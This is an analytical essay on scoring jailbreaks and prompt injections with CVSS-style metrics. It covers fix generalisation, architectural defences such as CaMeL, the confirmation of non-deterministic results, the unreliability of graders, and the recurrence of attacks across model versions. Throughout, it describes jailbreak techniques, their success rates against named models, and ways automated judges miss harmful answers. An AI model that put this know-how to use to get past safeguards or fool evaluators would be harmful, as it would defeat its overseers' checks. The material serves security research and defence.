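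At the other extreme, a jailbreak could count as fixed only when no prompt produces the harmful outcome. The public cares about this, and officials seem to have had something like it in mind when they demanded safeguards that can't be bypassed. But no vendor can test every possible prompt, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to entirely prevent universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. If that's right, every jailbreak of a capable model would stay short of Official Fix indefinitely. The metric would then not show whether a vendor had spent two weeks on the problem or ignored it.

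The technique is a better unit because it roughly matches what a CVE entry covers in ordinary software, where a patch for one bug counts as complete even though the program has others. A tester can check the fix by trying reworded prompts and new requests, much as they would to judge the technique's exploit maturity. If those fail too, the fix covers more than the exact wording of the original prompt.

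Techniques don't have clear boundaries, so a vendor can make its fix look complete by describing the technique narrowly. Amazon's technique could be defined as a particular way of presenting a codebase, or as any request that disguises a search for vulnerabilities as maintenance. Anthropic could block 99% of attempts under the first definition and a much lower share under the second. A fairly easy remedy is for the vendor to state which variations it tested and let somebody else choose a few more. Anthropic has promised to give the government its new safeguards for independent testing when it responds to significant jailbreaks, which would make this outside check possible.

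An assessment of a fix should still consider what the jailbreak produces, because not everything that gets past a classifier is harmful. A jailbreak that only gets answers to the harmless requests Anthropic blocks as a precaution achieves little. A report on a fix should include the technique's residual success rate and how many of those successes produced something an attacker could use.

### How well fixes generalise

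The evidence suggests that classifiers generalise surprisingly well, but that one trained on a single example of a technique won't recognise every variation, so the choice of test matters.

Peng, Michael, Sleight and colleagues (2024) tested how much a vendor can learn from a handful of jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. They took one example of each of several strategies, had a language model generate many similar ones, a step they called jailbreak proliferation, and used the results to train defences. The best defence was a classifier that checks requests before they reach the model. It reduced the success rate more than 240-fold on further attacks of the same kinds, and more than 15-fold on variants that differed from anything in the training data.

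That was encouraging because it meant a vendor could respond within hours of seeing a single attack. But the drop from 240 to 15 is large. If a variant worked 30% of the time before the fix, a 15-fold reduction leaves it at 2%, and 100 independent attempts would then have an 87% chance of at least one success.

Vendors have since moved towards training classifiers from written rules about what to block, before any particular jailbreak appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu et al., 2025) reported that such a system cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. The written rules, or constitution, behind Fable 5's biology classifier are a later version of the same idea.

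Results for Fable 5 support the same conclusion. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent it harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test before launch.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported less flattering results from 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks. Eleven techniques already known to 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on the first day, and the real number was probably higher because the suspension interrupted the testing. The same kind of test had found 91 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that jailbreaks remain a problem, which makes its evidence of improvement rather convincing.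 The results don't necessarily conflict with the partner's test, which found no failures but covered only single requests about cyberattacks.

All of these figures come from attacks chosen in advance or run for a limited time. In adaptive testing, researchers design attacks around a specific defence, and they have defeated many published defences that had looked nearly perfect. A vendor that wants to claim an Official Fix should therefore show results against people who knew about the fix and tried to beat it.

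### Ending the impact of a prompt injection

Vendors can handle prompt injection better by accepting that the model will sometimes follow instructions in hidden text, and designing the system so that the model can't do much damage when that happens.

For a malicious email to make the assistant forward the user's bank statements to a stranger, the model has to read the email, have access to the statements and be able to send something out. If the operator removes any one of these, the theft becomes impossible, however susceptible the model is to injected instructions. For example, the operator might let the assistant send email only to addresses the user has typed. Some legitimate tasks will then fail, such as replying to a new customer, but nobody has to judge whether a piece of text is malicious.

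CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, does this more selectively. Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works in four steps:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never reads emails or web pages, so text hidden in them can't change the plan.
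2. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address. This model has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before any action with consequences, the software checks those records against a security policy. If the program is about to send a bank statement to an address that came out of a stranger's email, it stops or asks the user.

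On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents against injection, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also requires someone to write policies, and users have to answer some extra questions and may start approving everything without reading.

CaMeL also doesn't protect the content that the second model extracts. A policy can stop a sentence planted in an apartment listing from redirecting the user's deposit to the attacker, but the sentence could still produce a glowing summary of a bad apartment.

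Later designs have extended the approach. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and uses the labels to decide which actions to allow. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally have to look at each page before deciding what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had the model write a full plan with branches before it looked at anything untrusted. This preserved up to 57% of leading models' performance. An attacker could still alter the screen's contents so that the agent took the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

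Official advice has also moved in this direction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, because language models have no equivalent of the separation between commands and data that largely solved SQL injection. The centre advised developers to put ordinary software controls around the model to limit what an attack can achieve. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In 2026 it argued that filtering inputs isn't enough, and that developers should design agents so that even a successful attack does limited harm.

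Models have meanwhile become harder to fool. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1) as its most robust yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. Greater robustness makes each attempt less likely to work, but it remains a partial fix because repeated attempts can still succeed.

For an injection, the remediation level should depend on whether the fix blocks the harmful outcome, even though blocking the technique is the better test for a jailbreak. This is because the harmful outcome of an injection is often a specific action by a specific system, which software can prevent. If Microsoft had made it impossible for Copilot to send internal data to an outside address, EchoLeak would have deserved an Official Fix, even if the model was still just as easy to manipulate. If Microsoft had only trained Copilot to ignore that style of email, the right level would have been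 Temporary Fix. The label should also include the outcome it covers, because a system that can no longer leak files may still give bad advice.

The same change can have a different remediation level depending on who makes it. If an operator cuts its own assistant's access to customer records, the change is a Workaround under FIRST's definition because the vendor didn't supply it. FIRST ranks a Workaround below a Temporary Fix, even though the operator's change may well protect that operator better than the vendor's Temporary Fix.

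### When the vendor can't reach the model

Almost everything above depends on the vendor controlling the model. The maker of an open-weight model can release a better version and publish a classifier to run beside it, but can't ban anyone or recall old copies.

Under a literal reading of FIRST's definition, the new version counts as an Official Fix because "an upgrade is available". That is reasonable for a prompt injection, since the companies that run the model are the potential victims and have a reason to install the upgrade, as they would for a web server.

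Official Fix makes no sense for a jailbreak when the model's old parameters still circulate, because the attacker would have to install the upgrade. Unavailable is the better label, since it also covers solutions that are "impossible to apply", and it should stay in place for as long as those parameters circulate.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for its own customers can add a classifier and close accounts, and its customers can't undo either. These measures count as a Workaround, because the company isn't the model's vendor, and they protect only that company's service. The same jailbreak could therefore be scored as Workaround on one website and Unavailable on a laptop running the same model, so a scorer would have to treat the hosted service and the downloadable model as separate products.

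## Report confidence: confirming a result that varies from run to run

A vendor has to believe a report before it can fix the problem. If the report says that a malformed file crashes a program, the vendor can confirm it by opening the file. A report that a prompt gets past a chatbot's safeguards is harder to confirm, because the chatbot may refuse the same prompt when the vendor tries it, even though the report is true.

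### The three values

FIRST's criteria for report confidence are roughly as follows. The jailbreak examples are an interpretation, since the specification doesn't mention AI models.

| Value | What must be true | Jailbreak example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Something seems to be wrong, but nobody knows the cause, or reports disagree about the cause or the impact | Screenshots of forbidden answers appear without the method |
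| Reasonable | Significant details are public and somebody can verify at least one impact, but researchers aren't sure of the root cause or can't see the source code | An outsider publishes the technique and other outsiders get it to work |
| Confirmed | Detailed reports exist or people can reproduce the flaw, and either the source code is available for checking or the vendor has acknowledged the flaw | The vendor says that the technique works |

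The "and" in the last row is a judgment call, because FIRST puts the two conditions in separate sentences without saying whether a report must meet both. Requiring both makes more sense, since FIRST's example of a Reasonable report is already a detailed write-up with an assurance that the result can be reproduced. On this reading, outsiders can't raise a flaw in a hosted model above Reasonable unless the vendor acknowledges it.

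### Applying the criteria to a model

FIRST's example of an Unknown report is an intermittent crash that nobody can reproduce. In ordinary software, that's a reason to wonder whether the reporter has misunderstood something. But a language model's output normally varies from run to run, because the model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

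*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models flipped between refusing and complying from one run to the next. The average flip rate was 19.4% at a temperature of 1 and still 7.8% at 0, the most stable setting. Testing each prompt only once put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt, and ten or more for decisions about deployment. That may be enough to classify a typical prompt, but confirming a technique that rarely works takes far more samples.

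The root cause is even harder to establish. In ordinary software, it is often a few lines of code. With a jailbreak, the vendor may know that its classifier rated the request as harmless without knowing why. If Confirmed required a known root cause, hardly any jailbreak would qualify. The root cause of a prompt injection is somewhat easier to establish, because the steps between a malicious email and a stolen file partly involve ordinary software that engineers can inspect.

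Models also have no close equivalent of source code. The vendor of a hosted model doesn't publish its parameters, and even published parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a program. Jailbreaks of open-weight models, which are the hardest to fix, are still the easiest to confirm, because anyone can reproduce them by running the same copy of the model with the same settings for as long as they like.

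A hosted model may change before anyone else tests it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated grading, excluded commercial models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. Sending harmful requests also frequently got the researchers' accounts suspended. Outsiders who try to confirm a jailbreak face the same risk, because their requests resemble an attacker's.

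That leaves acknowledgement by the vendor, which is in a much better position to check. It can test old versions and exempt its own staff from bans. It may also have a log of the original conversation, as Anthropic should for Fable 5 traffic less than 30 days old. In that case it can look up whether the model gave the reported answer instead of trying to reproduce it.

### How many replays a vendor needs

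If a technique succeeds 5% of the time, an honest vendor that replays it 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing every attempt fail, assuming the attempts are independent.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the vendor needs enough replays, n, that the chance of them all failing, 0.95ⁿ, is at most 0.05. Since ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4, the vendor needs 59 replays.

| True success rate | Chance that 20 replays all fail | Replays for a 95% chance of a success |
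|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 0.0001% | 5 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

Twenty failures in a row are therefore weak evidence, because they rule out only success rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. The researcher's figure may be just as imprecise, since one success in 20 tries is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%.

A vendor can easily run 59 replays, but an outsider whose account closes after ten blocked requests would need about six accounts. The replays also have to repeat what the researcher did. If the attack succeeded at the end of a long conversation, each replay has to include the whole conversation, not just the last message.

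Many attempts can also make a useless technique look effective. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open-weight model, with no jailbreak at all. None succeeded on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times, an automated grader found at least one success for half of them, and one author, after a rough reading, put the share at about 42%. So if a researcher reports that a technique worked once in 100 tries, the plain request might have done as well.

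### What a report should record

A report that others can check would include:

- the exact model version, the date, and whether the researcher used the app or the API
- the temperature, the system prompt and any tools the model could use
- the number of attempts and successes, the number of different requests they covered, and the rule for when to stop
- the same counts for the plain request without the jailbreak
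- the rule for what counted as a success, and which person or model (and model version) applied it
- an identifier or time for each successful conversation, so that the vendor can find it in its logs

The number of attempts can change which of two techniques looks more effective. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a technique that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that wraps it in fiction succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting technique had up to 25 attempts per request, while the fiction technique had one. In a second test, where each had up to five attempts, the fiction technique succeeded on 66% and the rewriting technique on 16%. The rewriting technique also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

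Even a careful report may not reach everyone who could confirm it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for improving how flaws in AI systems are reported, says that experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send reports, and that recipients don't share them with other groups by default. If a technique works on three companies' models, the researcher has to convince each company separately, and the same technique could be Confirmed at one and Unknown at another.

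### Whether the output was any use

For a jailbreak, report confidence combines doubt about whether the technique got past a safeguard with doubt about whether the answer would help anybody do harm. These are separate questions because a model can stop refusing and still produce nonsense. The second question doesn't arise with a stolen file, because the attacker either has the file or doesn't.

The two doubts can also be resolved differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic says it reviewed a demonstration of the technique in the Amazon report, but disputes that the results gave attackers anything new.

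Researchers have often counted a jailbreak as successful if the model did not refuse. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into a little-used language worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but they got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. The original paper's example showed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions, but the full answers contained nothing anyone could act on.

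They then paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken) and compared those ratings with several automated graders. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases rated the answers 0.48 higher than the people did on average. The team's own grader, which also scored how specific and convincing an answer was, came within about 0.01 of the people's ratings on average.

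Souly and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to make answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this effect more rigorously. They used mathematics and biology questions with known answers, because few people can judge whether a weapon design would work. They made models refuse these harmless questions through instructions, further training or wording that made the questions sound dangerous. Then they applied eight jailbreaks and counted how many of the resulting answers were correct.

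The "tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

Jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

Only answers that weren't refusals count towards the jailbroken accuracy. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and gets 45% right when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. Nikolić and colleagues found taxes as high as 92% for techniques that heavily rewrite the request, while a technique that fills the prompt with examples of compliance had almost no tax. Both kinds of technique could prevent refusals at similar rates.

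A large drop in a model's accuracy when it is jailbroken (the "jailbreak tax") is a good reason to doubt that the jailbreak is dangerous, particularly if the attacker can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates the capability gain lower in that case, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

But this loss of ability seems to shrink as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost only 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on questions that required more reasoning than on questions of recall. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on a meaningful loss of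 ability when arguing that a leading model is safe. A vendor that has confirmed a bypass of a current model should probably assume that the answers are about as good as the model's usual ones, unless it has checked.

### How far to trust the grader

Another AI model usually does the checking, because people are too slow and expensive. The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation technique on three small models, a search for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight techniques they compared. A grader that looked for specific and convincing answers gave it 2.7%, the lowest. One of the models had often translated the request back into English without answering it.

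More sophisticated graders both miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four of them with human labels for 596 answers. A classifier trained for the job found 97% of the harmful answers, but 16% of the answers it flagged were harmless. The other three, small general-purpose chat models given short instructions, raised few false alarms but found only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful answers.

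Gao's figures imply that people judged about 45% of the answers harmful. For the same answers, the classifier would have given a success rate of 53%, and the chat models 36%, 8% and 3%.

Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. This works well for the classifier, since 53% × 0.835 is 44%. For a grader that misses most of the harm, it lowers an estimate that is already much too low.

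Putting one sentence of refusal in front of a harmful answer also changed between 39% and 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts. A vendor using such a grader could run 59 replays, get several harmful answers that begin with a refusal, and record no successes.

The classifier in Gao's test agreed with people 90% of the time, but when Schwinn and colleagues tested it on answers to plain harmful requests, its accuracy was 45% for one model's answers and 58% for another's. Across their whole study, which used 6,642 human labels, four automated graders did little better than chance.

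Most of this difference probably comes from how the two studies chose their answers. Schwinn and colleagues included only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which removes the obvious refusals that any grader gets right. This makes their test harsh but also closer to a vendor's situation, since people don't submit bug reports about plain refusals.

False alarms also build up with repeated attempts. One attack in the study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the one the grader scores highest. For one model, this attack appeared to be the most successful, but it was the least successful once the researchers corrected for the grader's errors. They therefore recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first.

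The human labels mainly measured whether the model had tried to comply, so output instructions that would not work in practice could still count as harmful. The labels are therefore good evidence about whether a safeguard failed, but weaker evidence about whether the output was dangerous.

Stronger graders don't settle whether an attack succeeded. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) ran automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and sent every apparent success to a panel of five leading models from different companies. An attack counted only if at least four of them judged the answer harmful. Between 15.5% and 59.9% of the apparent successes met that threshold, depending on the model and the attack.

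One panel member labeled only 20% of the answers it graded as harmful, while the other four labeled 58% to 67% as harmful. Requiring four votes protects against one unusual grader. But Schwinn and colleagues found that graders can agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so people should also check at least a sample of the panel's verdicts.

### The disputed claim about Fable 5

Soon after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous poster known for jailbreaking AI models, announced that they had "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents to build the prompts and to have gotten useful information from Fable 5 about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what they said was the model's system prompt.

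Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. It added that its strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and the rest contained general information that was already public and gave no meaningful help towards real harm. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

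Some of the outputs may have come from Opus 4.8, the fallback for flagged requests, which would mean the classifiers had worked. But SecurityWeek doesn't report which model Anthropic thought had produced them.

Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* noted that neither side had published its full technical evidence and that no independent verification was available. Anthropic had the logs but also a new product to defend, and Pliny had a reputation as a jailbreaker to maintain.

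A scorer relying on the public record would have to choose Unknown, since the two accounts disagreed about both the cause and the impact. But a single value hides how much the two sides agreed on. Anthropic effectively conceded that a user can talk the model out of some refusals, so that part deserves Confirmed. The claim that someone had got past the classifiers was Unknown, because Anthropic denied it and nobody else could check. An expert could have answered the third question, whether the answers were useful, by reading their full text without access to the model.

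The two sides also used the word "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic said in June that a true jailbreak must bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. The draft framework it published in July defines jailbreaks more broadly, as unusual prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, including some that unblock only minor undesirable behaviour. The July definition is better for scoring because it lets a scorer confirm a bypass and then rate it as harmless.

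In the same July post, Anthropic invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anthropic decides whether the evidence they submit is good enough.

### Whether doubt should lower the score

In CVSS, a less certain report gets a lower score, so a vendor can lower a flaw's score more by not confirming the report, or by casting doubt on it, than by fixing the flaw. The email injection with a Base Score of 7.5 falls to 6.9 if the report is rated Unknown, which moves it from high to medium. An official fix with a confirmed report would lower it only to 7.2.

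Vendors of ordinary software have limited ability to do this, because outsiders can run the program and publish what they find. The vendor of a hosted model can suspend the outsiders' accounts, change the model and never acknowledge the report. Nobody else could then reproduce the flaw, and the report might stay at Unknown permanently, even if the vendor changed the model because the report was right.

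Vendors do need some defence against unverified claims. Attack software can produce thousands of apparent successes, and the panel in Franco's study rejected 40% to 85% of those against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, depending on the attack. A vendor that treated every claim as confirmed would spend much of its time on harmless answers and take longer to reach the real jailbreaks.

This is a good reason to verify reports before acting on them, but the CVSS reduction barely helps with triage. An invented report with a claimed Base Score of 10.0 still scores 9.2 when marked Unknown, so it ranks above a confirmed flaw with a score of 9.0. Keeping unverified reports in a separate queue would work better.

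Report confidence is still worth having as a label. FIRST dropped it in version 4.0 because scorers usually chose Confirmed, but they would probably use all three values for jailbreak reports. Publishing one value for the bypass and another for the harm, and leaving both out of the score, would be fairer.

A vendor that wants to keep a report at Unknown should also have to publish how many replays it ran, on which version and with which grader, because those details are much more useful to customers than the rating alone. For example, if it ran 59 faithful replays and a reliable grader found no successes, it could say with 95% confidence that the technique works less than 5% of the time on that version.

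## Whether the risk from a disclosed technique falls with time

The temporal metrics assume that the risk from a flaw rises after disclosure, as exploits appear, and then falls as fixes spread. Old jailbreaks sometimes follow that course on newer models, but some keep working, some come back in a later version, and some become more dangerous because the model has improved. If a vendor replays a technique 59 times without success, the result therefore applies only to the version tested, on the day of the test.

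### How software flaws age

The risk can rise very quickly, as it did with the Langflow flaw. It falls more slowly because each organisation has to install the patch itself, and many are slow to do so, as Verizon's figures showed. Old flaws therefore stay useful to attackers. Microsoft patched the flaw behind the WannaCry worm in March 2017, but the worm still spread through unpatched computers around the world that May.

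A fixed flaw can also return. In 2020 the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, accidentally reintroduced a flaw they had fixed in 2006, and nobody noticed until 2024. But a patched machine normally stays patched, so CVSS is right to lower the score for an official fix, even if 5% may not be the right amount.

### Sharp drops on hosted models

The earliest measurements for language models come from 2023, when OpenAI let developers choose between dated versions of the models behind ChatGPT. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou combined a famous role-play prompt called AIM with 100 questions that the models were supposed to decline. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5's rate fell only from 100% to 96%.

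Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from online communities for *Do Anything Now* (2023). The oldest of the most effective ones had been online for more than 240 days. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the major communities worked about as well in June as in March, then stopped working in the November version. That version refused even when the researchers used the prompts to ask what 1 + 1 is, so they suspected that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard, which apparently reacted to the prompts themselves. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time.

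*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested a different set of hand-written jailbreaks on the same three versions of GPT-3.5. The last column below shows how CVSS would have adjusted the score if a scorer had recorded no fix in March and a Temporary Fix from June. The other two temporal weights would have stayed at 1 because the prompts were public and plainly worked.

| GPT-3.5 version | Success rate of old prompts | Relative to March | Temporal multiplier |
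|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 77.2% | 100% | 1 |
| June 2023 | 66.1% | 86% | 0.96 |
| November 2023 | 51.3% | 66% | 0.96 |

The Temporal Score only partly tracks the fall in the success rate, because it misses the decline between June and November. It also describes only the old prompts. When the same study generated new prompts against each version, they succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three, so a customer who concluded from the falling score that GPT-3.5 was becoming hard to jailbreak would have been wrong.

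*JailbreakRadar* (2024) found a similar split by retesting attacks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, success rates fell for every attack except PAIR, which writes new prompts in response to the model's refusals. Rates on GPT-4 were steadier.

People can also stop using a prompt because they have moved on to another one. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on the website Jailbreak Chat to estimate which prompts people were choosing during 2023, and found that new favourites repeatedly displaced old ones. The estimates come from a model of users' choices rather than records of use. If they are roughly right, the number of people trying a given prompt can fall a long way without any fix. The exploit maturity metric has no setting for a technique that has become less popular.

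### How newer models cope with old techniques

Newer models tend to resist published techniques better. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. Success rates generally fell with each newer model, most clearly within one family. The counts in 0DIN's catalogue also fall from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The experts attacked the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart for AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The first system took them 10 minutes, because a publicly known technique worked. The second took more than seven hours and required a new technique. AISI doesn't name the systems, so they may come from different companies, and the 40-fold difference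 may not reflect one vendor's progress.

Progress is also uneven. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and says the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

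In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested this on four current models in July. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources. They then combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks and had experts assemble 500 more. An attack counted as universal if it worked on over 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as explosives or hacking.

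| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so the zeros apply only to fixed combinations of known techniques, not to new ones. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

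The assumption behind the temporal metrics holds reasonably well for the two well-defended models, where publishing a technique seems to eventually make it useless, but it doesn't hold for the other two. A technique that has been public for a year may be worthless against Fable 5 and reliable against Grok 4.5, so its age is a poor guide to the risk unless one knows which model it is used against.

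### Techniques that come back

A newer version of a vendor's model can also be more vulnerable than the one before it. The best evidence is in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested two techniques, both more than two years old, on three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. In the first, an attacking model rewrites the request once, using ordinary persuasion such as an appeal to authority. In the second, called tree search, the attacking model tries several rewordings, keeps the promising ones and builds on them.

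One-shot persuasion succeeded on 3.00% of requests with Opus 4.8, 0.42% with Fable 5 and 7.63% with Fable 5.1. Tree search succeeded on 8.52%, 5.02% and 8.75% respectively. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the most vulnerable to both techniques, and persuasion worked on it about 18 times as often as on Fable 5, which it replaced.

Franco used a newer attacking model for the Fable 5.1 tests, which probably explains some of the increase. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because a better attacker should also have helped tree search, which improved much less. Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities doesn't explain the increase, because the weak spots were in subjects such as psychological manipulation and white-collar crime, and requests to develop exploits almost never succeeded on either Fable model.

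Timm and colleagues tested expert-built attacks on the two most recent Grok models. The number of universal attacks for biology fell from 10 on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5, but the number in each of the other four areas stayed the same or rose. *REPRO* (2026), which describes an automated attack tool, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with very little change, though this was an impression from using the tool and nobody measured the rate.

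Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, separated old prompts from new ones more carefully. Mitra used an automated search to develop attacks against each of four generations of Gemma, Google's open-weight models, then replayed each set on the other generations. The replayed attacks succeeded between 1.4% and 7.9% of the time. Attacks developed against the model being tested succeeded 21.3% of the time on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4.

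Gemma 3 was therefore easier to attack than its predecessor, even though most of the old attacks failed on it. Mitra suspects that adding the ability to read images disrupted the safety training, but can't rule out other causes. Three runs per model were too few for statistical significance, although attacks succeeded more often in every Gemma 3 run than in any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

Old techniques also return when a different company launches a product. In early 2025, the threat intelligence firm KELA tried a prompt called the Evil Jailbreak on DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had already blocked its original wording in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the prompt worked on R1. CVSS handles this case fairly well as long as each product has its own score, because the score for GPT-4o can stay low while the one for R1 starts without any reduction.

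A technique that returns within one product is harder to score, because a scorer can raise the remediation level from Official Fix back to Unavailable only after somebody notices that the technique works again. With ordinary software, the vendor can add a test for each fixed bug and run it before every release. A vendor can do much the same with jailbreaks, but the test has to cover new wordings and run many times, and a drop in the pass rate from 99.6% to 92% is easier to overlook than a crash.

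### Old versions and released weights

A fix in the newest version of a hosted model doesn't help while the vendor still offers the older ones. Researchers could compare the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 only because OpenAI continued to serve them, which also meant an attacker could have chosen the March version. The risk declines in steps as the vendor retires each version, much as it does when companies gradually replace old software.

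A model's retirement date may depend on who hosts it. Abraham and Bucknall found in *Silent Updates* (2026) that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock planned to serve it until the following August. A scorer who checked only the developer's announcements would have closed both cases too early.

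Open-weight models have no retirement date. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 from a social media post and tried it on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It worked unchanged, with a 100% success rate and about 15 minutes of effort. V4-Pro had refused all the same requests when the testers asked directly.

The test used DeepSeek's own API, where the company could still add a filter. On downloaded copies, the jailbreak's success rate won't fall, though the harm may shrink as other tools become equally capable.

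### The same technique on a more capable model

CVSS assumes that the base metrics stay constant while the temporal ones change. With jailbreaks, the harm can grow even if the technique, its success rate and the defences all stay the same, because the next model is more useful to an attacker.

AISI found that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, so a jailbreak that unlocked hacking help then mostly unlocked low-quality help. Two years later the best models completed 50%, and one model had completed tasks that normally require a decade of experience.

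Jailbreaks used to make a model's answers worse, but Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest models now lose little of their ability when jailbroken. The 28 jailbreaks in their study were also easy to reuse. Each one put the request into a fixed template, 19 of them also used a cipher to disguise the text, and none needed an AI model to write anything.

More capable models may be more susceptible to some old techniques. Huang and colleagues noticed that small models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks because they couldn't follow the instructions. AISI says a similar effect may occur because a model can interpret a language or code that the weaker classifier monitoring it cannot. Across the models in one public competition, AISI found almost no correlation between capability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

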